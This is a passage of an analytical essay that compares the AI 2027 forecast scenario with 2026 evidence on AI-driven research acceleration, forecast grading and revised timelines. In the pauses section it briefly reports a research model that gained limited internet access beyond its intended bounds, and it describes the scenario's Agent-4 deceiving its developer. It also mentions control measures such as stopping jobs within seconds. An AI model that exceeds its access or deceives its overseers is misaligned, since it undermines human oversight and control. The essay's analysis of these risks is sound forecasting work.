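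Even a true fourfold gain in coding would not make research four times as fast. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If all research labour became four times as productive and the chips stayed the same, software progress would be 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project cited Greenblatt's private estimate that research labour had actually become only 1.7 times as productive. By the same formula, that would make software progress about 1.3 times as fast, a little below the 1.5 times that *AI 2027* projects for early 2026.

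### Faster research

The best measurement of overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the 19 months before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress was about twice as fast, and would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

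METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Comparing this with *AI 2027* requires removing the other causes and then the contribution of new chips. The first step leaves 80% of a doubling, which on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues calculated. For the second step, if software normally provides half of all progress, it must be advancing about 2.5 times as fast as it would without AI. The table gives the results of the same steps for other readings of the evidence, along with the interpolated date at which *AI 2027* reaches each multiplier.

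| Reading | Overall speed-up | Part due to AI | Software multiplier | Date in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's low figure | 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.5 | Early 2026 |
| Trend across all developers | 1.4 | 1.31 | 1.6 | Mid-2026 |
| METR's best guess, but half due to AI | 2 | 1.41 | 1.8 | Late 2026 |
| METR's best guess | 2 | 1.74 | 2.5 | January 2027 |
| METR's high figure | 3 | 2.41 | 3.8 | March 2027 |

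By METR's best guess, events in October 2026 were about three months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and colleagues put the lead at five months. The estimates range from roughly eight months behind to five months ahead, so the measurement is consistent with the scenario but too imprecise to confirm its pace.

The 1.4 in the table comes from including other developers' models. METR said this figure may differ from Anthropic's because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The index also consists mostly of tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't examine the 80% figure either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

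Anthropic's own statements were more cautious. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

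Tadepalli challenged the 80% figure at the end of November. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But a company also needs chips for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic increased its research compute in step with the gain in labour, AI directly caused less than half of the acceleration. Tadepalli infers what Anthropic did from its incentives, and the company's records could show whether that inference is correct.

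If Tadepalli is right, *AI 2027* is still close to schedule, with a multiplier of at most 1.8, compared with 1.9 in the story. Tadepalli's claim would matter more for takeoff, because during a software intelligence explosion a company could not keep adding research compute to match its growing AI workforce.

### Large teams of agents

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing. The search took about 20,000 hours of agent time, roughly the hours one person works in ten years of full-time employment. The job suited a large team because agents can search different parts of a database without waiting for one another.

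It is less clear how much of the judgement was Claude's. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. He called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them. In early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does.

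OpenAI's ten thousand agents had to coordinate more on the Navier–Stokes problem because they were working towards a single proof, but mathematicians had long considered that problem important. Both projects are good evidence that a company can organise hundreds or thousands of agents to produce a scientific result, but weak evidence of research taste, since a superhuman AI researcher would also have to decide which enzymes or theorems were worth the computing power.

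AI also looks more capable on easily checked tasks than it is on ordinary research work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that when software tasks are easy to check reliably, AI can complete tasks about 20 times as long as METR's with a 50% success rate. Redwood had expected them to be about four times as long. On tasks picked at random from the work inside AI companies, the length is a half to a third of that on METR's tasks. Together, these estimates imply that AI can handle checkable software projects 40 to 60 times as long as the typical internal tasks it can handle. A huge AI workforce could therefore finish the checkable parts of research quickly and leave people with a growing backlog of decisions.

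Human review already seems to limit how much coding agents help in ordinary software work. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study that Ars Technica covered in October. In the study, coding agents increased the amount of code but not the amount of finished software, because reviewers couldn't keep up.

### Grading the story

The AI Futures Project has graded *AI 2027* twice. In February 2026 it concluded that measurable progress during 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. This figure gives equal weight to each category of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, because seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The project sensibly preferred the lower number because it thinks the main uncertainty is how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

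Some individual predictions were far off. *AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2025 the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was 74.5%. The speed-up from AI was also below the forecast, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, above the forecast of $18 billion.

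In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the grade to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions, so the two grades cover different sets of predictions. In the story, China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 and makes computing power a national priority. They saw no sign of this and recorded it as a clear miss. The story's six-month Chinese lag was about right, since one index put it at seven months. The leading American companies were closer together than in the story, which has OpenBrain three to nine months ahead. In February the project judged them to be at most two months apart.

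Most other forecasters had expected slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-produced proof on one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

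Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, though he takes the 70–90% figure from the AI Futures Project's own grading. He also compares the scenario's projected revenue of $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026 with Anthropic's revenue of around $65 billion a year.

The 80% time horizon, an important measure, is well behind the projection. For AI to match the story's speed, the central run of the project's original timelines model needed this horizon to reach about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Todd had predicted 6 hours and thought in October that this was on track. Forecasters therefore have to explain why research has sped up as much as in the story, or more, with a horizon 20 times shorter than projected. Less capable AI may help companies more than the model assumed. Redwood's results suggest another explanation, that AI's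 horizon is much longer on easily checked work. Either would allow research to speed up considerably before AI could replace the people who direct it.

### How the forecasters changed their minds

During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic all moved their forecasts later, partly because critics found errors in their model. The replacement model they published that December gave even later dates. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had expected research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention to cause delays, describes the three as drifting towards its own position. This trend reversed in the first quarter of 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved earlier by a similar amount.

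The August update changed these dates only slightly but based them on different evidence. The forecasters had become dissatisfied with time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. So they also extrapolated revenue and the speed-up AI gives to coders, which they call coding uplift. Their simplest model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the gain doubled every 5 months and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

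log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months,

and ends in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, which the AI Futures Project considered plausible from Anthropic's staff surveys, the date becomes November 2027.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. The agreement deserves only modest weight, since the same few people guessed the inputs for each method. They tried not to look at the results while guessing, but Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's result before he chose his inputs.

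The November revision was much larger. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. After METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of dating the superhuman AI researcher (SAR):

| Method | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
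| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's ratings of how far AI has automated its research | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only those runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All the forecasters then expected the SAR to arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

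Most of these methods draw on data from one company, and Lifland and colleagues said the METR assessment was their biggest reason for the change. When a model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, either the model or the observation may be wrong. The forecasters looked mainly for faults in the model. Tadepalli's criticism appeared 18 days later. If AI caused less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, the measured speed-up is much less surprising, and the dates should move part of the way back.

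### Pauses in the race

OpenBrain continuously trains and improves its models until it finds evidence against Agent-4 in autumn 2027. A committee from the company and the government then votes on whether to slow down, as Lifland told AXRP. OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, with much less capable models. In August it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From September 20 to October 1 it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

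The pauses are evidence against the simple view that competition prevents any company from stopping. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, also called on the industry to slow down in September, when the race between American companies was already closer than in the story. But OpenAI was responding to a clear incident, whereas OpenBrain has only ambiguous evidence that Agent-4 is deceiving it.

The pauses also sacrificed little progress. If OpenAI's software multiplier was about 2.5, as estimated for Anthropic, it lost four weeks of ordinary software progress in the 11-day September pause. At Agent-4's multiplier of 50, a pause of the same length would lose a year and a half. A company that accepts the first loss may not accept the second, so the pauses are weak evidence about the decision that determines the story's outcome.

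In August the AI Futures Project decided to forecast what would happen if companies went as fast as technically possible. So a series of short pauses could delay the SAR past 2027 without showing that the forecasters had misjudged the technology.

### Evidence about the start and evidence about the speed

The coding trials, staff surveys, time horizons and revenue figures are mainly evidence about when takeoff starts. They indicate how close AI is to doing a company's coding, and models with completely different projections of what follows can project the same results for these measures. For example, the AI Futures Model and METR's simpler model both project that AI will take over more research throughout 2026, but only the first includes superhuman taste.

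According to the project's February grading, takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029 if everything kept going at 65% of the predicted pace. That calculation applies the delay in 2025 to the years of automated research. But slow progress on a bug-fixing benchmark is at best indirectly linked to how quickly an AI researcher would improve its successor, and the link depends on Lifland's expectation that an early start and a fast takeoff go together.

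Only a few observations bear directly on speed. Lifland and colleagues tested their model against a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 and a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, so the gain more than tripled in six months, from 20% to 70%. The model gave later dates with both figures than with the November figure alone, because many runs that reached 1.7 by November were climbing even faster than the two figures imply. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

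The other direct evidence is about research taste. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 was already more efficient than the best human experts. After seeing early results from that research, Lifland raised by about a tenth his estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves. The same August update made the projected takeoff somewhat slower by simulating the training runs a company needs before it can benefit from better software. The evidence gathered during 2026 therefore changed the model's start date much more clearly than its takeoff speed.

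Accurate predictions about coding agents can't confirm the later steps, which depend on a different ability. Once AI has surpassed human coders in *AI 2027*, most of the further acceleration comes from AI choosing better research, where feedback is slow and no test suite can show whether a direction was worth pursuing. Nothing so far has tested Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate that humans alone would need 19 years to get from the SAR to the superintelligent AI researcher. Better evidence would be a multiplier that keeps rising after AI does all of a company's coding, while the chips available for experiments stay the same.
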